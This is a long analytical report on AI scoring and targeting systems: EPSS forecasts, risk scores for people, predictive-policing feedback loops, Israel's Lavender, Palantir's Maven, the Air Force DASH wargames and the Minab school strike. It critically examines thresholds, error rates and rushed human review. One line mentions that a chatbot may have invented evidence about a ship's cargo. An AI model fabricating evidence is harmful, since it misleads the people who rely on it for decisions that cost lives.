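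According to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, the third version of EPSS lost a little accuracy over two years, and the developers had to remove several data sources that had stopped updating. Users can compare each month's forecasts with what happened and with a simple baseline, and ask for retraining when the model's lead over the baseline shrinks. They should also review their thresholds when a new version arrives, because a cutoff of 0.10 may select a different number of flaws than before.

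Jacobs and colleagues warn that attackers might deliberately switch to low-scoring flaws if defenders neglect them, or manipulate sources such as GitHub, a website where programmers share code. False attack code could raise the scores of harmless flaws and waste defenders' time. In 2023 the researchers had no evidence of either tactic, and they expected their many separate sources to limit the effect of manipulation. Defenders can look for a switch to low-scoring flaws by tracking what share of exploited flaws had low scores. A rising share would show that something is wrong, but the cause could also be an outdated model.

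If guards patrol only the places with the highest forecast scores, attackers can learn which places are left unguarded. Sending a fifth of patrols to randomly chosen low-scoring places makes the guards harder to predict. It also provides information about places that would otherwise go unobserved.

When events are rare, even a careful test may include too few cases to be conclusive. EPSS caught three of the 11 flaws in Martinuz and Ceravolo's second period. If the cases were independent, that result would be compatible with a true recall of about 6% to 61%. Evaluators can combine several periods or countries if they are comparable. They can also forecast more common events that tend to precede a conflict, such as troop movements or violent protests, and separately test how often those events lead to one.

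### Judging a warning that people acted on

Suppose a tool gives a 30% chance of an attack on a market, the commander doubles the patrols, and nothing happens. The patrols may have prevented an attack, or nobody may have planned one. If the commander credits every quiet week to the warning, no outcome can count against it. But an evaluator who counts every quiet week as a false alarm will give the worst scores to the warnings that prevented attacks.

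A better approach is for the tool to give a separate forecast for each possible action, such as "a 30% chance with the usual patrols and 15% with double patrols". Evaluators can test both forecasts over many cases if they have a record, written before the outcome, of the forecasts, the time and the action taken.

A lottery can then separate the quality of the forecasts from the effect of the response. Suppose 200 markets are each given a 30% chance of attack, but the army has extra patrols for only 100 and chooses those markets by lottery.

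| | Markets | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Usual patrols | 100 | 31 |
| Double patrols | 100 | 14 |

The first row suggests that the forecasts were well calibrated, and the difference between the rows suggests that the extra patrols prevented about 17 attacks. If both groups had suffered five attacks, the forecasts would have been much too high and the patrols would have made no visible difference. Evaluators should also count attacks near the protected markets, because attackers may have moved there.

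Assigning patrols by lottery is easiest to defend when there are too few for every market. If the army has enough, it cannot reasonably leave markets exposed for the sake of a test. But if it sends extra patrols only when the forecast risk is 30% or more, evaluators can compare markets at 29%, which get no extra patrols, with markets at 31%, which get them. The two groups face nearly the same risk. This comparison needs many cases close to the threshold and measures the patrols' effect only there.

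A failed attack can still leave evidence, such as a bomb that guards found beside the market. EPSS benefits from this because its sensors count unsuccessful attempts, so attacks on a company that has fixed a flaw can still appear in the data. However, publicity can change what attackers do. A description of the EPSS model on ThreatCluster suggests that adding a flaw to the US government's list might discourage attacks, because defenders hurry to fix it, or encourage them by drawing attackers' attention.

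Conflict prevention is harder to judge. If mediators respond to a warning and the two sides never start fighting, there may be no failed attempt to count. Evaluators can look for other signs, such as whether the armed groups called up fighters before the talks and sent them home afterwards. These signs can support a judgement about what would have happened without the mediation, but they cannot prove it.

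## Scoring people and places for risk

A wrong forecast about a place such as a street market mostly wastes the time of the guards sent there. When a security service forecasts what a named person will do, a mistake can lead to that person's arrest or death, and the service may never discover the error.

### How a person gets a score

Suppose a country has 2,000,000 people, of whom 200 are planning attacks. Its security service knows 40 of the 200 and wants software to find the rest. It first chooses a label, the answer that the program should learn to reproduce, by marking the 40 as attackers and leaving everyone else unlabelled. It then collects features, which are recorded facts that the program can compare, such as phone contacts, journeys and changes of address. The program finds which features are more common among the 40 than among everyone else and scores each person by how closely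 they resemble the 40. Officials then choose a threshold and decide what to do to the people who score above it.

Engineers call this positive-unlabelled learning, because they have confirmed examples of one kind and none of the other. The unlabelled people include the 160 unknown attackers, so the program can't treat them all as harmless. For a group of people with the same features, it can use the relation

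share who are attackers = share who are known attackers / share of attackers who are known.

Suppose 10,000 people change phones every few months and often visit a certain border town, and four of the 40 known attackers are among them. If a security service guesses that there are 200 attackers in total, it knows one in five and will estimate that the group contains 4 ÷ 0.2 = 20. This estimate relies on the guess being right and on the known attackers being a fair sample of all attackers. If police were already watching the border town, they may have identified half of the attackers there, and the group would then contain only eight.

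Without a reliable total, the program can still rank people, but its scores, like those of face recognition software, are not probabilities.

Features can come from records compiled for another purpose. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares several state surveillance systems, including IJOP in Xinjiang, China, and Sfera in Russia. IJOP connects to records such as second-hand car databases, and Sfera uses data from public services, local administrations and passports. More sources give a program more data to compare, but they also add errors, such as outdated entries.

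### Arrests and contacts as stand-ins

A service with too few confirmed attackers to learn from may use a more plentiful record, such as arrests. But arrests depend on what the police do as well as on what suspects do. Suppose two neighbourhoods have 10,000 residents each, and 100 people in each carry illegal weapons. Police search 30% of the residents in the first and 5% in the second, and arrest every carrier they find. They make about 30 arrests in the first neighbourhood and five in the second. A program trained on these arrests will rate residents of the first neighbourhood as six times as risky, although the real risk is the same. Testing the program on next year's arrests won't reveal the mistake if the police keep searching in the same way.

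A better test uses an outcome that the police do not produce. Suppose a city lists 400 people as likely to be shot and sends officers to visit them. Over the next year, hospitals treat 12 of them for gunshot wounds, along with 12 of another 400 people whose scores fell just below the threshold. Police arrest 60 people from the list and 30 from the other group. Because the two groups had the same number of gunshot injuries, there is no sign that the visits protected anyone. The extra arrests may only mean that officers paid more attention to people on the list, though they seem to show that it picked out dangerous people.

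Contact with a suspect is a useful lead but weak evidence. Suppose 10,000 people in the invented country have exchanged messages with a known attacker, and 50 of them are attackers themselves. A contact is 50 times as likely as the average resident to be an attacker, but 9,950 of the contacts are harmless, including relatives, neighbours and tradespeople. If the service labels contacts as attackers, the program will learn to find people who know suspects, and each person it flags will add more contacts to the next round.

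EU law bans some predictions that an individual will commit a crime. Where such scores are lawful, their effect depends heavily on the threshold.

### What a threshold does in a large population

If the invented country's program has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, it flags 160 of the 200 attackers and about 2,000 of the 1,999,800 other people. Its precision is therefore about 7%. A stricter threshold would give a very different list.

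| Threshold | Attackers flagged | Others flagged | Attackers missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 | 200 | 100 | 33% |
| Loose | 160 | 2,000 | 40 | 7% |

Lowering the threshold from strict to loose adds 1,860 people, of whom 60 (about 3%) are attackers. The precision of the whole list therefore overstates how likely the people near the bottom are to be attackers. An official deciding whether to lower a threshold needs to know the precision among the people who would be added.

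If officers spend an hour reviewing the existing files on each of the 2,160 people on the loose list, they do little harm and may find 160 attackers. Detaining everyone on the list would imprison about 2,000 harmless people and still leave 40 attackers free.

A second check can shorten the list. If it catches 90% of the attackers on the list and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless people on it, 144 attackers and 100 others remain, a precision of 59%. This works only if the second check uses different evidence. An officer who rechecks the same phone records will see the same suspicious pattern in most of the harmless people.

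### Why records send a patrol back to the same district

Programs score districts much as they score people, usually from past incidents. Suppose districts A and B each have 100 incidents a month. Police record half of the incidents in the district they patrol and a tenth in the other, where they depend on residents to report them. After a month of patrols in A, the records show 50 incidents there and 10 in B. A program that sends the patrol to the district with more recorded incidents will keep choosing A every month.

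This is a feedback loop, in which a system's output shapes the data it later learns from. District B would need more than 500 incidents a month for its recorded total to exceed A's. The program would also appear to work well, because 83% of the recorded incidents happen where it sent the patrol.

How police allocate patrols determines whether the error lasts. Suppose they instead divide patrol time among districts in proportion to last month's recorded incidents, and the share of incidents they record in a district rises steadily from 10% when it gets no patrols to 50% when it gets all of them.

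| Month | Patrol time in A | Recorded in A | Recorded in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50 | 10 |
| 2 | 83% | 43 | 17 |
| 3 | 72% | 39 | 21 |
| 4 | 65% | 36 | 24 |

The patrols gradually approach an equal split because residents' reports keep adding information that does not depend on the police. If police recorded only what they saw themselves, a district that started with 70% of the patrols would produce about 70% of the records and keep its share indefinitely.

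Police could also correct the records by dividing each figure by the share of incidents recorded. This gives 50 ÷ 0.5 = 100 for A and 10 ÷ 0.1 = 100 for B. They would have to estimate those shares from a source that doesn't depend on patrols, such as a survey asking residents whether they had been victims of crime. Using only residents' reports to the police is simpler but adds a different bias if people in one district trust the police less.

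Missing records can make a place look emptier or safer than it is. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes a map that the Israeli army used in October 2023 to monitor the evacuation of northern Gaza. The map divided the territory into 620 blocks and coloured each by the proportion of its residents who had left, estimated mainly from the locations of more than a million mobile phones. Officers told journalists that the map informed which actions they could take and which weapons they would use. Israel had cut the power lines to Gaza, so many people could not charge their phones.

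Suppose a block had 1,000 phones, half their owners left, and 300 of the remaining 500 phones ran out of power. Software that treated every silent phone as an evacuated person would show the block as 80% empty when half the people were still there. It isn't publicly known how the Israeli system treated silent phones.

### What officers reported about Lavender

Lavender is an Israeli system that reportedly ranked people in Gaza as suspected militants during the war that began in October 2023. Most of what outsiders know about its use comes from +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation published with its sister site Local Call. The main sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and used AI to generate targets. Fortune (2024) notes that +972 shared their accounts with the Guardian, so the newspaper's coverage did not add a second set of witnesses.

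According to these officers, Lavender gave almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It based the ratings on the characteristics of known members. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar "target machine". The book's suggested features include belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequently changing phones or addresses.

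In earlier wars, the officers said, the army bombed only senior commanders in their homes, after someone had checked the evidence against each one. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, it decided to treat every member of Hamas's armed wing as a target. It now needed such a tool because it had not routinely tracked the junior members and did not know who they were.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's selections and judged 90% of them correct. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people as potential targets. A senior officer, whom +972 calls B., said that this number changed constantly with the rating threshold. On days when the army ran out of targets, it attacked people with lower ratings.

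### What "90% accurate" leaves open

The officers' 90% is a precision figure, because the staff checked only people whom Lavender had selected. It does not measure how many militants the program missed. If the figure applied to all 37,000 people, about 3,700 were marked as potential targets by mistake. With a sample of 300, the margin of error would be about 3.5 percentage points either way, which gives a range of roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. It is not known how many of them the army attacked.

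A precision of 90% is plausible for such a system. If it wrongly marked 3,700 of more than two million harmless residents, its false positive rate would be about 0.16%, slightly worse than the rate in the invented country. Its precision would still be much higher, because militants would make up more than 1% of Gaza's population, compared with 0.01% in the invented country.

The figure's meaning is less clear. +972 describes it once as accuracy in identifying people affiliated with Hamas and once as the share of targets who belonged to its military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza, so the difference could be large. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. A program trained on such labels will flag people who communicate like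 civil servants. If the staff who checked the sample used the same loose definition, they would have counted a flagged police officer as a correct result.

The 90% figure also applies only to the threshold used when the staff took the sample. Suppose Lavender first marked 20,000 people with 95% precision, and a lower threshold then raised the total to 37,000 with 90% precision overall. Precision among the 17,000 added people would be only 84%. B. said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the program began to mark police and civil defence staff.

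Positive-unlabelled learning can give useful estimates if the known cases are representative and someone checks the results, so Human Rights Watch goes too far in arguing that it depends largely on guesswork when applied to a whole population. Its other objection is harder to answer. The laws of war presume that a person is a civilian, but a rating based on contacts and phone habits casts suspicion on people for behaviour that may be entirely lawful. People in a war zone have many innocent reasons to change their phones and addresses.

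### Twenty seconds for each name

B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each person and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The officers mainly checked that the target was a man, since they believed the armed groups had no female members. At 20 seconds each, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Spending an hour on each name would take more than 150 people working eight hours a day for a month.

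The check could catch only women marked in error. If 100 of every 1,000 people marked were errors and 20 of those were women, removing the women would leave 80 errors among 980 people and raise precision from 90% to about 92%. The officers said no procedure existed to find men whom Lavender had marked in error, such as a militant's relative or someone with the same name and nickname as a militant.

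The army also had to find the person before a strike. According to +972, a tool called "Where's Daddy?" alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's home, often at night. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool with this function, which tracks mobile phones, but warns that phone locations are not accurate enough to establish where a particular person is. If a marked man has given his phone to his brother, the strike will hit the wrong person even if the rating is correct. The officers said that people in Gaza changed phones all the time. If 90% of marked people were militants and 85% of them (an invented figure) still had the phone linked to them, only about 77% of the alerts would concern a militant carrying his own phone.

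Even when the army identified a target correctly, a strike could kill others in the house. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, a 2026 interview with the lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak, Rehak concludes that the army configured the system to cause at least 1,500 civilian deaths for every 100 targets. But 15 was an upper limit for each strike, so the actual number could have been lower, or higher if, as +972 reports, the army's software miscounted the people in each home.

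Some officers defended Lavender. One said that during a war it was not worth spending an analyst's time on a junior militant, and that he accepted the margin of error. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His argument has some force, since grief and anger can distort judgement. But to show that Lavender was better, the army would have to compare its errors with those of analysts who had time to examine the evidence, and the officers describe a choice between the program and almost no examination.

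### The army's denial

The Israeli army rejects this account. In an April 2024 statement, published in The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". A longer explanation by the IDF (2024), last updated in October 2026, is broadly consistent with that statement.

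| | Officers who spoke to +972 | Israeli army |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A program that rates residents from 1 to 100 | A database that organises and cross-references intelligence |
| What it produced | Up to 37,000 potential targets | No list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack |
| Human check | About 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that the target was a man | Independent examination by an analyst, then approval by an authorised officer |
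| Errors | About 10% | Fewer because of such tools, but no figure |
| Expected civilian deaths | Up to 15 or 20 allowed for each junior militant | A separate assessment for each strike |

The disagreement may arise partly because the army mostly describes what its procedures require, while the officers describe what they did. An army could require an independent examination even if its staff spent only 20 seconds on it. The denial that any such prediction takes place is harder to reconcile with other evidence. In a 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said that his unit ranked the results and set the threshold, and that the army had used the tool in Gaza in May 2021. He also stressed that people made the final decisions. Human Rights Watch believes that the tool was Lavender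 or another tool built on the same technology.

The army claims that these tools benefit civilians as well as its own analysts. In a statement quoted by Ynetnews, it said they had "minimized collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process". But Steven Feldstein, who studies the military use of AI at the Carnegie Endowment, noted that the army appeared to accept more civilian casualties than before and argued that faster targeting under those conditions raised the number of deaths. Both could be partly right, because a tool can lower the error rate per target while the number of targets grows so much that more people die. For example, if the error rate falls from 20% to 10% and strikes rise from 100 to 1,000, mistaken strikes increase from 20 to 100.

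### What has been established since 2024

Lavender's existence is not in dispute, and the 2023 lecture shows that the army had a tool for ranking people. The figures of 37,000 people, a 10% error rate and 20 seconds still depend on the officers who spoke to +972. *From Democracies to Autocracies* repeats the 10% figure. Woodcock and Rehak use press reports based on anonymous sources, including reports by Yuval Abraham, who wrote the Lavender investigation. Abraham also co-directed *Naza*, a 2026 documentary in which soldiers describe the army's methods. Their testimony may support his earlier account, but the film is not an independent investigation.

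Woodcock also cites a much larger figure of 850,000 targets, which is separate from Lavender's output. She attributes it to the arms company Elbit Systems, as a count of targets detected in real time in Gaza and Lebanon between October 2023 and the end of 2025. She does not say in the interview how many of these were people or whether the same target could be counted more than once, so the figure cannot support her suggestion that the army may have targeted half of Gaza's population and infrastructure.

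Rehak also argues that targets had no real factual basis if the army lowered the threshold whenever it had aircraft to spare. That practice would make the amount of evidence required depend on how many aircraft were free, which has no bearing on whether someone is a lawful target. There could still have been evidence against a given person, even with a lower threshold.

According to RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence institute, the evidence points to a use of AI that favoured speed over accuracy, but nobody can fully check the reports unless the army gives access to its systems. Some of the disputed points could be checked with less access. An independent examiner could recheck the sample of several hundred people if the army released their ratings, the definition of "Hamas operative" used at the time and the evidence for each decision.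 Approval logs, if the army kept them, would show how long officers spent on each name.

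## Military planning and target selection

A rating such as Lavender's can put a name on a list, but several steps lie between the list and an attack. The targeting cycle is the armed forces' term for finding, checking, choosing, striking and assessing targets. AI now contributes to nearly all of these steps, and a mistake in an early one can carry through to the strike.

### What software contributes at each stage

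Suppose an air force wants to cut off an enemy's fuel. Its database lists a walled yard in a port town as a military fuel depot.

Software can nominate such a target by pulling it from the database or by searching new pictures for unusual activity, such as tankers arriving at night. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story made with the AI Now Institute, gives a fictional example of such a search. In it, change-detection software flags twelve sites in a month, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go.

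Israel's Gospel system recommends buildings and other structures as targets, whereas Lavender rated people. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco group both with Ukraine's Delta as systems that sift intelligence from many sources, usually to support targeting. A building is easier to find than a person because it does not move, but its use can change.

Analysts therefore have to check that the yard is still a depot and that it is not on the no-strike list of protected sites. Software can help by collecting the latest pictures, showing the age of each record and pointing out contradictions. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that American air planners have recently done most of the work on their target lists in spreadsheets and slides, and that different commands often hold different versions. If an officer moves a site to the no-strike list, a unit with an old copy may still attack it. A shared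 database removes that risk, but any wrong entry then reaches every unit.

As with Lavender, people also need enough time to check the output. In the fictional Airwars case, an analyst has three minutes to review a man's risk score, skips some of the evidence and confirms the score.

Ranking orders targets by their value to the commander. It requires predicting the effect of an attack, such as how many days the enemy's tanks would go without fuel, and judging how much that effect would matter. A high rank is not evidence that a site listed as a fuel depot is still one.

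Planners then match weapons to targets. They may want a building to be unusable for a week, to collapse, or to remain standing with its contents destroyed, and each result requires a different weapon. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that AI tools can make this choice reliably, although they expect the tools to save time by showing which weapons, aircraft and crews are available. They consider software much better suited to assigning aircraft to hundreds of targets, because parcel companies solve similar scheduling problems every day. But like a parcel company's program, which takes each address as given, a program that schedules air strikes would not check whether the yard should be a target.

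Planners turn the finished plan into orders that list times, call signs, radio frequencies and refuelling points, details that people find tedious and sometimes get wrong. Older programs can already do much of this drafting without AI, because the main documents have a rigid format. A language model could help write the accompanying instructions, which are in ordinary prose, or prepare a version for allies that leaves out information they are not allowed to see.

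After the attack, software can compare before-and-after pictures, and language models could help process the crews' mission reports. The pictures and reports show what the weapon destroyed, but not whether the original nomination was right. If the yard had become a bus garage, a picture of burnt vehicles under a collapsed roof could still be mistaken for evidence of a successful strike on a fuel depot.

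### Maven and the work of 2,000 people

The Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, combines many of these steps in one program. The XVIII Airborne Corps, a US Army headquarters, first tested it in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well. By 2022 it was central to the corps' targeting, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that 20 people did work that had required 2,000 during the Iraq war in 2003. Maven had 20,000 active users by 2025, and every American combatant command (a headquarters responsible for a region or a function) had licences by early 2026.

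If both teams handled the same number of targets, the staff time for each target fell by 99%. The comparison is much weaker evidence of AI's contribution, because sensors, networks and weapons also changed in those 19 years. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco attribute the corps' new way of working to the combination of a large shared database, AI tools and flexible displays. Some of the saving may simply come from staff no longer typing the same data into several systems.

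It is also unclear whether the 20 include the people who keep the software running. Palantir employs former senior officers, some of whom do this work at the headquarters of US Central Command, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times.

The ratio also leaves out how many targets each team got wrong, how many civilians died and how long anyone spent checking. Some of the 2,000 people presumably did work that could be dropped without harm, such as copying coordinates, but others may have caught errors as they worked. Much depends on how commanders use the time they save. Twenty people working 12-hour shifts would have 240 hours in total, enough to spend more than two hours on each of 100 targets but only about 14 minutes on each of 1,000.

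### Tests of machine-made plans

A course of action is a proposed way to carry out a whole task. For the fuel depot, it might specify which aircraft attack, from which direction, and with what jamming and refuelling. Like a target nomination, it is an operational output that depends on analysis, such as locating the enemy's radar, and prediction, such as estimating how likely a missile is to get through.

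In 2025, the US Air Force tested software for this kind of planning in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The first took place in April, according to CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions*. The Air Force claimed that AI made planning seven times as fast without adding mistakes.

In the second DASH wargame, in July, six companies and an Air Force team had two weeks to write software that chooses the best available weapon system for a target. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, the software read each new task and returned a ranked list of weapons, often with reasons. Developers first watched battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons, work without AI. They then tested their tools with the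 battle managers in 45-minute simulations. At the end, the organisers compared people using the tools with people working without them.

The third experiment, in September, covered more complicated tasks, such as protecting a drifting navy ship. Participants came from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom.

| | People | Software |
|---|---|---|
| July: plans produced | 3 in about 16 minutes | 10 in about 8 seconds |
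| September: time taken | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute |
| September: workable plans | 48% | 97% for the best tool |

Two officers gave different figures for the speed of the July tools. Major General Robert Claude gave reporters the figures in the table, by which the software answered 120 times as fast, or 400 times as fast counting the time per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said recommendations arrived 16 times as fast. The two may have been describing different tools or different parts of the work.

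Descriptions of the plans' quality also differed. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that Claude said the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that the errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gives the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor proposed for cloudy weather. Henley's account for the Air Force, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, puts the software's accuracy on a par with people's. Both descriptions can be true, since people make unworkable plans too. In one case, only 70% of a tool's recommendations were valid, though Ohlund said that a single fix would have raised this above 90%.

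Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems, or roughly 300 per problem. At 70% validity, about 90 of every 300 would be unusable. No planner would read all 300, so the share of good plans near the top of the list matters more than the overall share, but the Air Force's account does not include that figure. Checking plans also reduces the gain in speed. Checking ten plans at two minutes each would take 20 minutes, longer than the people in July took to write three plans of their own, although the planner would still end up with more options.

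The software's much better result in September came from a comparison that favoured it in several ways. The 97% is the score of the best of several tools, while the 48% is typical human performance. Picking the best score raises the figure even if all the tools are equally good. For example, if six tools each produced 30 plans and would each get 85% right in the long run, the highest of the six scores would typically be about 93%. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* does not state how many plans each percentage is based on.

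Conditions also differed from those of real planning. Ohlund told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026) that the organisers had deliberately taken participants outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and people forgot or misremembered details that the best software retained. But the company behind the 97% tool had first reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the text into a form its program could use, which staff in a war may not have time to do.

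The September simulation also could not fully include weather, so staff added effects such as airfield closures by hand. Its result therefore does not show that the tools had stopped proposing infrared weapons in cloudy conditions.

Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and producing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. Still, the experiments suggest that software can help planners consider more options. A sergeant in the July test said that he would automatically have thought of a reconnaissance aircraft for one task, when a satellite might have done it without putting a crew at risk. An officer in September described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. Such outputs can serve as a first draft for someone with the time and knowledge to correct them. The series continued in 2026 with another two-week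 experiment (Henley, 2026).

### Ammunition and the 72-hour air tasking cycle

Faster targeting strains other parts of a military operation, because artillery that fires more often runs out of shells sooner. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose extending Maven to ammunition supply. Staff currently forecast demand, collect stock reports from each unit, draft orders and plan deliveries, largely by hand. These reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Software with access to fire plans, current stocks and road conditions could keep a draft order up to date until a commander decides to send it.

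Software that allocates supplies would only work with reliable stock figures. If an artillery unit has 40 shells but someone records 400, the software will send the lorries to other units. A supply officer can discover the mistake by telephoning the artillery unit.

Their larger proposal concerns air strikes. American planners need 72 hours to prepare a day's flying, a timetable that dates from the Vietnam War.

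| Stage | Hours before the flying day | What AI might do |
|---|---|---|
| Set objectives | 72–60 | Not assessed |
| Develop and nominate targets | 60–36 | Keep one current list for all commands |
| Match weapons and assign aircraft | 48–18 | Show what is available and draft the schedule |
| Write and send orders | 18–12 | Fill in and format the documents |

Planners lock the target list 36 hours before the flying day. Adding a target after that means taking an aircraft from another mission, which changes escorts, tankers and timings throughout the plan. A separate procedure handles unexpected targets, but only a few aircraft stand by for it. In 2003, General Tommy Franks was repeatedly frustrated at having to wait three or four days to hit known targets that had suddenly become urgent. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco estimate that software could reduce the time needed to assign aircraft from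 12–18 hours to a few hours, including review.

These are projections from Maven's results and from parcel delivery, as neither of the proposed systems exists. Much of the data they need is in the spreadsheets and slides of individual units, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider getting access to it harder than writing the software. The comparison with parcel delivery is also limited, because a courier can retrieve a misdelivered parcel and does not work under enemy attack.

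They also warn that leaders who see how fast the software is may cut the people and time available for judgement, and that a force that has done so will cope badly if the software fails. Officers may also check less because they believe the system has already compared everything. Commanders could use the hours saved to examine plans and consider alternatives, or to attack sooner and more often. How they use that time can matter a great deal, as the first day of the American war with Iran showed.

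### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, two Tomahawk missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, southern Iran. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. Most of what outsiders know about the causes comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg or CNN, and much of the other coverage repeats one of those two investigations.

The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and the main American intelligence database still listed it as a Guard facility. Satellite pictures showed the school and the base in one compound in 2013, but by 2016 they showed a fence and a separate school entrance, Straight Arrow News reports. Pictures from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings, according to the Los Angeles Times.

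An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said the analyst recorded the changes in a system not connected to the main database, so the old classification remained.

The military also had more general warnings. CNN's sources said the targeting system marked some Iranian records as outdated and in need of review, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason and said this contributed directly to the strike on the school. Aydogan (2026), summarising CNN's report for Anadolu Agency, adds that much of the intelligence behind the first targets was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated intelligence on mobile and more threatening sites first and left fixed sites largely unverified.

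In late February, the American government ordered an overwhelming first attack. Officials told Bloomberg that this order left less time to settle the target list. The attack hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Planners had loaded the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day. Staff once spent hours preparing such lists, but Maven cut much of that work to several minutes.

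Targeting officials may also have relied on imagery about seven years old that did not show the school, according to a New York Times report cited by the Free Press Journal. This is hard to reconcile with the pictures from 2018, unless the officials' imagery was older than reported or nobody recognised what it showed. The Free Press Journal also reports that staff remained highly confident that the site was a Guard facility.

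Central Command had cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one. The officials said no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site, both because of the cuts and because planners chose not to involve the team. Such reviews were routine but not compulsory. They include mapping civilians near a target, so a review might have found the school, but the officials could not say whether it would have been enough.

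Some Central Command staff also expected Maven to reveal outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but Bloomberg could not establish why. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but said that users of such tools often come to expect things the contract does not promise.

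### The dead and the unpublished inquiry

Counts of the dead differ.

| Source | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Bloomberg | More than 150, including at least 123 children |
| Minab's prosecutor | 156, including 120 pupils |
| Letter from US senators | At least 175, including about 120 children |
| Iranian state media | At least 168 children and 14 teachers |

The most detailed count is the prosecutor's, reproduced in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). It lists 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. Amnesty International gives the same total. The senators' July letter (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) gives a higher total but includes about as many children, so most of the difference is in the number of adults. The state media figure for children differs widely from the others.

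The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, which began in March. Lawmakers cited by Egypt Independent said that the Pentagon assigned it to a general from outside Central Command, who submitted a first version in April, and that Central Command had held that version since. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress that the inquiry was nearly finished but "complex" because the school stood on an active cruise missile base (Stewart and Zengerle, 2026). He did not mention the fence or the separate entrance in that description.

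In June, senators tried to block the defence secretary's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted its findings on the Iran school strike, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). By October, officials planned to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, while draft laws in both houses of Congress would force its release, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. On 22 November, the Russian site 72news.ru, relaying an article in The Atlantic, reported that the causes were still undisclosed.

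### Bad data, haste and the part played by AI

The strongest evidence is of problems with the data. Commercially available satellite images showed a school, and both investigations found that an analyst's observation never reached the main database. A strike based on that database could have gone wrong without AI. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention the bombings of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and a hospital in Kunduz in 2015, both before Maven existed.

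The evidence of haste is also fairly good, because CNN's sources and the officials who spoke to Bloomberg described it separately. But the two groups could overlap, and officials under investigation have a reason to blame the timetable. Publishing the inquiry would help settle this, because its investigators examined computer logs and messages as well as interviewing people.

Much less is known about the AI's role. No published account shows that a model mistook the school for a barracks or invented evidence against it, as the chatbot may have done with the Chinese ship's cargo. Maven reused an old classification made by people and helped put the school on a target list. Some staff trusted the program to find errors of this kind, which is automation bias whether or not the software worked as designed. Palantir has said that its product was not at fault, which is consistent with this account,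 although the company has an obvious interest in saying so.

According to CNN's sources, the targeting system carried warnings about old records. If Maven's users saw them, the failure lay in the decision to proceed. If the warnings did not carry over into Maven, people may have taken their absence as a sign that the records were sound. These failures call for different remedies, and the published accounts do not show which one occurred.

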